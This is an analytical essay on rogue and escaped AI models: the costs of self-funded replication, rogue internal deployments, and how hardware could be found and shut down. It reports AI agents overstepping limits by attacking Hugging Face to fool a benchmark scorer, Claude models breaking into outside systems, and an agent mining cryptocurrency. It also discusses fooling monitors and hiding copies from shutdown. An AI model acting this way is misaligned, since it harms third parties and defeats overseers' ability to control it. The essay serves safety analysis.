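Converting instances to human-equivalents takes more guesswork. An instance running continuously works 8,760 hours a year, more than four times as long as a full-time employee. By hours alone, the 58,000 to 92,000 instances of Qwen would equal about 250,000 to 400,000 people. A million human-equivalents would take about 11,400 pairs of H100s and cost $500 million to $800 million a year. A very successful criminal operation could therefore reach METR's upper range, provided that an hour of the model's work is as good as an hour of a person's,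 which is not the case for models that often fail at long tasks.

The rent for each Qwen instance is only 25 to 40 cents an hour. A model that could do a person's job over the internet should have little trouble earning that. Finding enough work for tens of thousands of instances would be harder, especially if they had to hide what they were.

### Buying cards and stealing time

An agent with human helpers might buy hardware instead of renting it. A top gaming card has enough memory for a compressed Qwen3.6-27B. If a computer with one of these cards costs $3,500, lasts three years and draws 0.7 kW at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, buying and powering it would cost about $1,800 a year, a fifth of the rent for the cheapest A100. A budget of $200 million a year would then sustain about 110,000 such computers. But people would have to receive them, plug them in and find buildings that could together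 supply almost 80 MW of electricity. A few hundred computers would be much easier to manage.

An agent pays no rent for hijacked accelerators, so the comparison between income and rent no longer applies. The number of copies it can run on them depends on how many badly protected accelerators it can reach, because the copies would run out of suitable machines almost at once. Air and colleagues put the time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. If every copy made another each hour and there were enough machines, one copy would become more than 16 million within a day, which is about the number of H100 equivalents in the world.

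Someone who wants a model to spread can also pay to rent the hardware it runs on. Air and colleagues name state-aligned groups and criminals as likely users of self-replicating agents, for spying or for keeping access to systems they have already hacked. These copies might never earn any money, and their number would depend on their operator's budget.

### Competition for accelerators

Escaped copies running on 4,600 pairs of H100s would use only 9,200 chips, less than 0.1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A million instances of Qwen, at 20 to a pair, would need well under 1%. AI companies already want more accelerators than factories can make, but this shortage is more likely to hurt the escaped copies by making chips more expensive to rent than by leaving none available.

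A legitimate company can run the same model on the same chips without paying money launderers or moving every time a provider closes its account, so it can afford to bid more than an escaped model when chips are scarce. If the rent for two H100s rose from $5 to $15 an hour, the most copies that $200 million could keep running for a year would fall from 4,600 to about 1,500.

The price of the work would also fall. At Moonshot's current price, a copy of Kimi K3 that sold its services honestly would have to sell nearly 1,200 tokens per second around the clock to cover its rent. If a better model came out and the price halved, it would have to sell twice as many. An escaped closed model would start out better than any model the public could download, but open-weight models are only three to seven months behind. Once they caught up, customers could get equally good work from an established company.

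Legal work is therefore a poor way for an escaped model to fund a growing number of copies. Crime is a better way, because legitimate companies don't compete for the income. Better models will probably reduce that income too, since banks can use them to detect fraud and human criminals can use them to commit it. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger. People may also become harder to fool as they receive more convincing machine-written fakes, such as false invoices.

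### The largest models and the newest chips

Large models raise the cost of getting started much more than they reduce the final number of instances. A model with ten trillion parameters needs about 5.3 TB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, which would fill nine servers with eight H100s each. If each server held a few of the model's layers, ordinary data-centre links could carry the results from one server to the next. At $2 per chip per hour, the nine servers would rent for $144 an hour. An income of $200 million a year would pay for about 160 copies, and if each ran 100 instances, there would be 16,000 instances in total.

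But the first month would cost about $105,000, compared with $3,650 for two H100s or $730 for one A100. A newly escaped model has no money and cannot earn any until it is running, so it would need a stolen account, a helper or an unusually generous trial offer.

Air and colleagues accept that hosting the most capable models may take specialised infrastructure, but they don't think this will remain a barrier. The escaped model could train a smaller one on its own answers, or install an open-weight model to do most of the work. The population might then be large and cheap to run, but consist mostly of a different, weaker model. Whether that counts as success depends on the original model's goal.

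Governments could also try to keep new chips out of the escaped model's reach. That would require much stricter checks on cloud customers than exist today, and it wouldn't affect the millions of accelerators already in use. The effect would grow over time. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year while the escaped population's stayed the same, the population's share would fall to an eighth of its original size in three years. Its old hardware would also become less competitive, because companies with newer, faster racks could produce and sell the same output for less.

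### Would such a population matter?

Some people who take AI risk seriously consider this threat overrated. A commenter on Segerie's post argues that escaped agents would live "at the fringes of human society", constantly avoiding detection. To remain relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing power. Once they spent large sums, they would have to deceive the police and anyone else who might notice. The commenter thinks superintelligent systems could do all this, but that models near human level would do more damage by subverting important institutions from inside. Companies and governments will deploy millions of other models, some perhaps misaligned, and give them sensitive work.

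The 9,200 H100s that $200 million might rent have about 1% of the computing capacity of New Carlisle. Even if they were all in one place and did nothing else, they would need at least four years to repeat the training of Grok 4. Escaped copies running on this much hardware could fine-tune themselves, but they could not keep up with a leading developer.

That comparison assumes that the developers keep improving their models as fast as they can. If governments made them slow down because their models had become dangerous, escaped copies would not have to slow down and might gradually catch up. But governments able to enforce a slowdown on the largest companies could probably also restrict the sale and rental of accelerators. Some copies would get around the restrictions, which would make the slowdown less effective but not necessarily useless.

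Segerie mainly worries that the population might be impossible to eliminate. Even if it stopped growing, it could persist like an endemic virus, because one surviving copy could restart it. Segerie also expects natural selection to make the population more dangerous, since the copies that hide and earn best would leave the most descendants. If two varieties started in equal numbers and grew by 20% and 10% a month, the faster one would be eight times as common after two years. For models that can adapt fully and resist shutdown, Segerie puts the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60%.

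The commenter finds the argument from natural selection fairly weak. Selection does need differences between copies, and copies with identical weights have few. Their notes and harnesses could differ, and fine-tuning could change their weights, but most random changes to a model make it worse. Evolution would probably be slow unless the copies deliberately experimented on themselves. The 60% is also Segerie's personal judgement, not the result of a calculation.

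Even a small population of copies could do harm. Stealing $200 million a year would be a serious crime wave, whatever the thieves did with the money. A hundred instances could attack a hospital or help someone build a weapon without growing in number. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also warns that criminals could steal the weights from an escaped copy, whose server might be less secure than the company's own. This would be a risk even if the copy never supported itself.

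### How developers treat replication

Developers once gave replication a prominent place in their safety policies but now give it a minor one. Air and colleagues describe the change at OpenAI, where replication used to belong to a tracked category, meaning that a high enough score could hold up a model's release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication has instead been a "research category" since April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes research categories as areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking, and says OpenAI is still working out how the harm might happen and how to test for it.

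Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that a company must also defend against moves it can't describe in detail, especially when the danger is autonomous replication. METR had also published a fairly detailed description of that danger five months earlier. In OpenAI's defence, an agent that hijacks servers needs hacking skills, which the company does track. Under OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, being unable to shut a model down also counts as a loss of control. But an agent that paid for its servers with money from fraud might need no exceptional hacking skills, and could become impossible to shut down without triggering any of the tracked categories.

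Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, made autonomous replication a threshold for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", which called for further tests and faster preparation but did not automatically require the safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and later decided that replication at the level it had first considered did not justify the stricter safeguards.

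Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and left replication out of the thresholds. Version 3.4, in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Anthropic revised the policy twice in the months after Palisade's experiment but did not restore replication. Its own experiments with television boxes came later, in October, and neither company appears to have changed its thresholds in response.

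Anthropic still assesses the risk that a model could copy its weights to an outside server and then pay for or steal more computing power. In its February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic thought that even a successful escape was less likely to end in catastrophe than most of the other routes it examined. It also suggested that catching a model in the attempt might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it, presumably because the company would learn that the model was misaligned. It is reasonable to count on this benefit only while failed attempts are much more common than successful ones and somebody notices them. Anthropic expected both to be true of Opus 4.6.

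The report also mentions a "substantial risk" that an escaped model would have to shut down because it ran out of money or ran into technical errors. Anthropic prudently gave this little weight in its assessment. Opus 4.6 later did well at installing models in Palisade's tests, so technical errors may be less of an obstacle than the company expected. Nobody has published a test of whether the model could then pay the rent for a year.

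Anthropic's August risk report still listed escape among eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong. The company also raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, in which the models' weights had stayed on the company's own servers. In its current policy, Anthropic likewise expects the near-term danger to come mostly from systems that AI companies use internally, where a model already has accelerators to run on and doesn't have to pay to rent them.

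## Can a model escape supervision without leaving its developer's data centre?

If a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, stayed in its developer's data centre, it would have almost everything an escaped copy lacks. The weights are already on the accelerators, technicians repair the machines, and the developer pays the bills. An extra copy running on a server with eight B300s would also be easy to overlook, because the server has only about 0.002% of New Carlisle's estimated computing power.

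A model that escaped supervision inside the data centre would be harder to notice because the developer's own agents write software, start jobs and run experiments all day. When Anthropic searched for signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests, it had about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model had written and done) to go through, which would take one person about 900 years at one a minute without a break.

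A rogue internal deployment could begin when an agent starts jobs that nobody asked for, perhaps including another copy of the model. It could also begin when agents that people started divert their computing power to unauthorised work. That would use no extra accelerators, so the developer could not detect it by counting the hardware in use.

### What METR found inside four companies

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report on what AI agents could get away with inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's systems. METR also collected incidents in which agents had exceeded their instructions,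 including some that companies had reported privately. One researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude and looking for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents.

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". It concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

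80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video presented by Rob Wiblin, explains how much hardware a rogue deployment could get. An agent usually works with the permissions of the employee who started it, so it could get roughly as much computing power as that employee. At Anthropic, Rein found that an agent might be able to start an unwatched cloud job with enough hardware for about one copy of a frontier model. Batching lets one copy run many agents at once, so even a minimal rogue deployment could consist of dozens of agents.

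An agent would also need the weights to load another copy of its own model, and OpenAI and Anthropic both require two people to approve access to them. But the agent might not need that approval if it sent requests to a copy the company already runs or installed an open-weight model.

The agents would not have to earn money to pay for servers either. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. A model that earned nothing would soon lose a rented server, but on its developer's hardware it could keep running until somebody noticed.

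METR identified a fairly mundane motive, which is that extra computing power is useful to agents whatever the task, because they often have a fixed budget of it and training rewards them for appearing to finish the task. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use an older model through an account that had no credit left, so it searched online for someone offering a free model and used that instead. METR found that agents routinely cheated or overstepped their limits on hard tasks. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

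Rein could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but the models were far worse at this than he was. When given 32 strategies for getting past the monitoring, half of them effective, Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones. Rein estimated that the company would catch a misaligned Claude within days or at most weeks, because Claude would have to take many actions to achieve anything. METR adds that monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR tested the monitoring from inside only at Anthropic, so there is less direct evidence about how quickly the other three companies would notice a misaligned model.

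### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months later, agents at OpenAI carried out an unauthorised operation far larger than the minimal kind METR had considered plausible. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. However, all the sandboxes could reach one internal server that supplied software packages.

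According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when agents in training started leaving one another notes on this server and then used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the agents' improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Early the next day agents were back on the internet, and by that evening they had a new message board.

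OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine what happened next. After six days at the company, they reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

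Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to check their methods. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to the search for solutions as a motive. In either case the attack gained them nothing, because the scorer never checked their methods.

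The agents used passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, together with flaws in the company's software. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code and data. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

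Two days later, an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to the agents responsible. That was eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face and eleven days after the agents had regained internet access, close to the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder.

### Whose computers ran the agents?

Throughout the attack, the model ran on hardware that OpenAI controlled. The agents were part of OpenAI's own tests, and METR notes that Hugging Face sometimes rejected their requests as automated traffic from an OpenAI server. The agents also used other people's computers to carry out commands, store files and pass on requests, which a computer can do without running a model. One of these computers belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face described it as a base for the whole campaign, according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected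 two other enterprise tech companies*.

OpenAI had already given the agents a lot of computing power, so they did not need to seize any accelerators. If the internal model is about as large as Kimi K3 and each server runs 64 instances, 700 agents working at once would occupy eleven servers. Renting these at $64 an hour each would cost about $17,000 a day. The true figure could be much higher, since long texts take up more memory and many of these agents wrote millions of tokens.

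OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the message board let agents pool computing power from separate tests. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents that had nearly used up their budgets agreed to try experiments that might ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. OpenAI had set a separate computing budget for each agent, but this did not limit what the agents could do as a group.

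OpenAI's technical report neither describes a theft of weights nor explicitly rules one out. METR's investigation did not cover how far the agents had got into OpenAI's systems. One reason for concern is that on 19 July agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored passwords and other secrets. OpenAI says this cluster supports the virtual machines in which agents act. Controlling those machines is different from controlling the accelerators that run the model or the storage that holds its weights. OpenAI still moved the internal model's weights to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys, which was a sensible precaution after such a break-in.

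The largest file in OpenAI's account of the attack was 731 MB. Agents brought it into the company's systems through the package server. Kimi K3's weights are about 2,000 times as large. A limit on outgoing data could have made stealing weights very slow, but it would have done little to prevent the attack, which needed only short commands and small files.

### What stopping the runs achieved

No outside computer is known to have held a copy of the model, so OpenAI could end the operation by stopping the agents' runs. This was tested by accident at about 01:30 on 12 July, when, according to METR's data, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time. By early that morning, the eleven agents that had done most to coordinate the attack had all stopped. METR does not know why, but suspects that something other than their budgets ended the runs. Work on the attack fell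 sharply, partly because these agents had stopped and partly because the attack had not produced anything useful about the scorer. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

Measures that left the agents running had achieved much less. When OpenAI rebuilt the package server in early July, it closed the known routes and erased the agents' messages. But the company had trained the internal model while agents were using the earlier board, and the next batch of agents showed the same habits.

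Ending a run also did not remove what an agent had left behind. The agents that gained administrator access on 19 July used a different internal model, and got in partly by using keys and code that earlier agents had stored on the package server. Responders later deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An agent can therefore cause harm after it stops running, even if it never moved any weights, if another agent finds and uses what it left.

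OpenAI was also slow to stop the tests. Its monitoring raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders didn't begin stopping them until 17:37. In that time, agents read the 956 secrets and took full control of one of the machines running their sandboxes. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July it found another version still in light use. A developer may need several days to find everything it wants to stop, even on its own hardware.

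These events fit METR's conclusion in May fairly well. A large unauthorised operation lasted for days while nobody understood it, then ended soon after OpenAI investigated it seriously. However, staff had already investigated the agents' activity in June and early July, and both times had allowed testing to continue or resume. METR's finding that agents could not withstand a determined investigation is reassuring only if investigators recognise what they have found. METR's definition of a rogue deployment fits these agents only partly, because OpenAI knew they were running but not what they were doing.

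The investigation also took a lot of computing power. The transcripts were so long that METR's researchers had to leave most of the reading to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of API access that OpenAI provided. Those instances made mistakes and sometimes described the attackers too charitably. Since the same model had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that it had also misled the researchers on purpose.

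OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Such monitoring existed in July but did not cover these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors by studying this incident, so they may do worse on incidents unlike it.

### Four incidents with Claude

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and a fourth in September, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises built by an outside partner. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet.

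In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public collection that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped once it concluded that they were real. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

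Anthropic runs these exercises itself before it releases a model, and it keeps Claude's weights private. The models therefore almost certainly stayed on hardware the company controls, as OpenAI's did. They also used very little of that hardware, since each run used a single instance for 10 to 34 hours. At about $1 an hour for an instance of a frontier-size model, even the longest run would have cost roughly $34. Mythos 5 did look for money during its run, but only to buy a phone number so it could register an email address. It then found a free email service.

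Anthropic discovered the incidents after the runs had ended, too late to stop them. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but the company identified it only in August, after its first search had missed a set of transcripts. OpenAI's agents, working in large numbers, crashed a server and set off several alerts in June and July, whereas a single instance of Claude that broke into outside systems went unnoticed for about seven months.

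Anthropic stresses that the models stuck to their assigned tasks and never worked together or tried to hide what they had done. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now considers the models' behaviour misaligned. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

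Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this type of behaviour. Separate monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning was misleading. This weakens the case for relying mainly on written reasoning, which METR had hoped companies could do.

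### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

In at least one documented case, an agent used accelerators for a purpose of its own. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), researchers affiliated with Alibaba were training an agent called ROME when it began using some of their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations in return for digital coins. It also opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do either, and the behaviour set off internal security alarms.

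Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes the researchers' description of such behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools by itself. They saw the mining as a by-product of learning to do tasks, not as evidence of a plan to get rich. Mining with accelerators now generally earns much less than they cost to rent, so it makes sense mainly for someone who is not paying for them, such as an agent inside a data centre.

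The researchers did not report that ROME started another copy of itself. But the case shows that an agent can divert hardware without help from a person, and that this can be easier to notice than an agent misusing the computing power it is normally given. Mining takes computing power away from training and involves contact with outside computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, were using their accelerators to run a model, which is what OpenAI expected those accelerators to do.

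| Case | Agents involved | Who controlled the hardware running the model | Did weights leave? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | About 1,200, of which 700 joined the attack | OpenAI | No known case | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI later stopped the runs |
| Claude incidents | One instance per run, seven runs | Almost certainly Anthropic | No known case | The runs finished before Anthropic noticed |
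| ROME | One agent in training | The researchers, at least partly on Alibaba Cloud | No known case | Alarms went off and the researchers tightened restrictions |

### Is an internal model a contained one?

In November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026) reported this in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

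Keeping a model internal removes some dangers. Criminals cannot use it through an API, competitors cannot train their own models on its answers, and the developer can set tighter limits on outgoing data. A company worried mainly about misuse or theft therefore has good reasons not to release a model.

None of this protects against what the model might do while working for its developer. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and only a small number of employees used it, for research. Those limits did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents needed only an internet connection to reach its servers.

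Internal use can also be less well protected than public use. OpenAI ran its tests without the safeguards it applies to its products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. When it later ran the same kind of test on a model with the instructions and harness from its ordinary products, the model's tendency to compromise computer systems fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Developers could apply more of these safeguards internally, and OpenAI has begun to do so. But some tests have to measure what a model can do without them, and employees often give agents broad permissions because constant approval requests slow their work.

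Outsiders also have less chance to find problems in an internal model. Wiblin points out that companies have usually published their evaluations of a model when they release it, and that these evaluations do not cover weaknesses in the company's own systems. METR tried to fill this gap with its study, but companies took part voluntarily.

Anthropic earns money by releasing models, so it has a commercial reason to reject keeping them internal. The events of July still support its statement, but they do not support releasing a model that staff cannot control. Every released model also runs inside the company that made it, so release would add the dangers of public use without removing the internal ones.

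A developer that does not trust a model at all can stop running it. On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and inference with the internal research model and with models derived from it. It had already locked down the weights, and when METR's researchers arrived a few days later, they could not send the model any questions. The weights cannot run without accelerators, so in this case the need for hardware does contain the model. However, the developer can no longer use the model either, even to study what went wrong.

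## Could people find and switch off the hardware?

OpenAI could end all use of its research model because it knew which machines were running it. If copies were running somewhere else, people would have to find the hardware, get the authority to switch it off, and do so before the model moved. This is easiest when all the copies are in one developer's cluster, harder when they run on rented servers in several countries, and harder still when they run on many small household devices.

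### What gives hardware away

The largest data centres are impossible to hide. Some use as much electricity as an American state, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity* (2026). The server that can run Kimi K3 is tiny by comparison.

| Trace | Anthropic's site at New Carlisle | One server with eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the computers | 1,037 MW, as much as 860,000 American homes | 14.5 kW, as much as a dozen homes |
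| Heat | As much as 690,000 electric room heaters | As much as ten |
| Size | Eighteen buildings | 168 kg |
| Cost | About $39 billion | Several hundred thousand dollars, or up to $46,000 a month in rent |

The site's electricity could run about 71,500 of these servers. One server would stand out on a household's electricity bill, but a supermarket typically uses more than ten times as much electricity as one server. A utility that sees only the meter reading cannot tell a server from a workshop.

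Heat is similarly ambiguous. In 2021 police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit after a drone detected unusual heat. They expected a cannabis farm but found about a hundred computers mining Bitcoin. A rented server is even harder to spot, because it stands in a building full of similar machines.

Purchase records help investigators find new accelerators, since few companies make them and large orders are easy to trace, but they help much less with second-hand chips and gaming cards. The volume of network traffic is also a poor guide, because a busy server sends its customers only about a tenth as much data as a high-definition video stream. The destination of the traffic can reveal more. An agent that attacks companies leaves network addresses in their records, and investigators can try to follow these back to the server.

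For rented hardware, the best evidence is usually the bill, which connects a machine to an account and a source of money. A single copy's bill would look like a small company's. But if a population of escaped copies spent $200 million a year on servers, it would have to move almost $17 million a month through the financial system without banks noticing where the money came from.

### One developer's cluster

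A developer can stop a model on its own cluster within minutes of deciding to. Ending one run doesn't affect other users, but withdrawing a whole model interrupts everyone who relies on it. Noticing a problem can take much longer, as it did at OpenAI.

The developer might also be unwilling or unable to act. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six increasingly drastic responses. The developer can monitor the model, revoke its network access and passwords, or shut it down. The data centre's operator can turn off the building, network companies can disconnect it, and finally the utility can cut its power. The early responses could fail if the developer refuses for commercial reasons, the model has taken over the monitoring, or people cannot agree that they have lost control. A capable model might cause several of these failures by deceiving or threatening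 the people in charge.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if US officials then wanted to cut the power, the officials could not do so both quickly and legally. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that electricity law does not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court could order the operator to shut down, but the model might copy itself elsewhere before the judge ruled.

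Cutting the grid connection might not stop the computers. When a power line failed near Washington, data centres drawing 3.1 GW switched to backup power in about 30 seconds, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. Officials would also have to block deliveries to the generators and wait for them to run out of fuel. Some new sites plan to generate most of their own power. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 such projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity.

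Officials have been getting more practice at taking data centres off the grid, though they intend the computers to keep running on backup power. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators so that homes would have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). PJM, the largest US grid operator, has proposed making the switch to generators compulsory when supplies run very low (Slashdot, *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*).

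A forced shutdown would also affect many people unconnected to the model, because it would stop every other job in the building and a sudden drop in demand can disturb the grid. ZURB reports that lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago after the switch near Washington. Reducing the load over several minutes would be safer.

None of this makes a cluster physically hard to stop. The operator's staff can turn off the grid supply and the generators, and in a national catastrophe officials would probably not wait for perfect legal authority. Colgan and colleagues are more concerned about a moderately dangerous model on known hardware, where the harm is serious but not enough for everyone to ignore the law.

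### Who can order a shutdown?

In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to create that authority. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. A company could have to pay up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for lacking the required controls, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, says no existing law guarantees that developers can shut their models down.

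The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. This would include the leading developers but not a small company running someone else's model on a rented server. The article describes the emergency power as applying to deployed models. Depending on how the final law defined deployment, the power might not cover a model used only inside a company, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

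In November the bill was still one of several proposals. California's governor had issued an order in September to help create a state-level kill switch. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would decide, what they could shut off or when. Colgan and colleagues think the proposals focus too much on the decision and too little on carrying it out. The neglect of how to carry it out seems more serious for containment, because an official with clear authority would still need to know which building to contact.

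Governments already have some narrower powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call. Such an order can stop customers from using a model, but the company can still run it internally. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. A recall would do little about copies of the weights that were already outside the developer's control.

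Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These reports could start an emergency response, though the law does not let the state shut a model down. Even 24 hours is long compared with the hour or so that a copy of a model took to make another in Palisade's tests.

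Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reports that the British government rejected a kill switch in September. The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a good argument against relying on a national ban, but a weaker one against having the power to stop a model running in a British data centre.

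### Copies on rented servers

A cloud company can usually close a customer's account and stop its server within minutes. Its terms of service allow this, so it doesn't have to go to court, and no other customer has to lose service. But the company first has to learn that the customer is a problem, and a model with a plausible business behind it might give few signs of that.

Colgan and colleagues imagine a medium-sized company that licenses a closed model, adapts it for security work and runs it as an agent on rented hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and disguises the money it extorts as consulting fees. It also gives the company false records, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer has no control over the hardware, and the hardware provider sees a verified customer that pays its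 bills.

Investigators would probably have to work back from the attacks. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their most important needs was to establish who or what was responsible. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that anyone ordering a shutdown must also first find the least disruptive measure that would work, identify who controls it and reach that person. If the servers were in five countries, they might have to persuade five companies and apply to five courts. Formal legal requests between governments often take months.

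Stopping the machines one at a time could easily fail. A model that moved as fast as the copies in Palisade's chain could change machines 26 times in a day if another machine were always available. Police would need to identify as many copies as possible and stop them at the same time. Even then, one missed copy could restart the population, as happened when the Toronto researchers tried to clear their own network.

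If the provider could not tell which of its machines held the copy, it might have to shut down a whole room or building. A data centre's other tenants may include banks and hospitals, so a provider would want strong evidence first.

### Could copies stay hidden?

METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication considers agents that expect the authorities to look for them. They would spread over many small clusters with no obvious connection to each other, rather than gather in one large data centre. METR accepts that a determined search might find many of these clusters. But if the agents were good at staying anonymous, it thinks most clusters would survive and the authorities could not practically shut them all down.

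A simple calculation shows why the last few would be so hard to remove. Suppose there are 100 clusters, the authorities have a 5% chance of finding each one in any month, and finding one gives no clues about the others:

clusters left = 100 × 0.95^months

After five years, about five would remain on average, and the chance that at least one had survived would be 99%. This assumes that the agents never replace a cluster they lose. But it also assumes that every cluster is separate, which favours the agents. Criminals often reuse an account, a supplier or a piece of code, and one such mistake could expose dozens of clusters at once. Current models also make many mistakes on long tasks, so METR's argument applies better to a future model that makes few.

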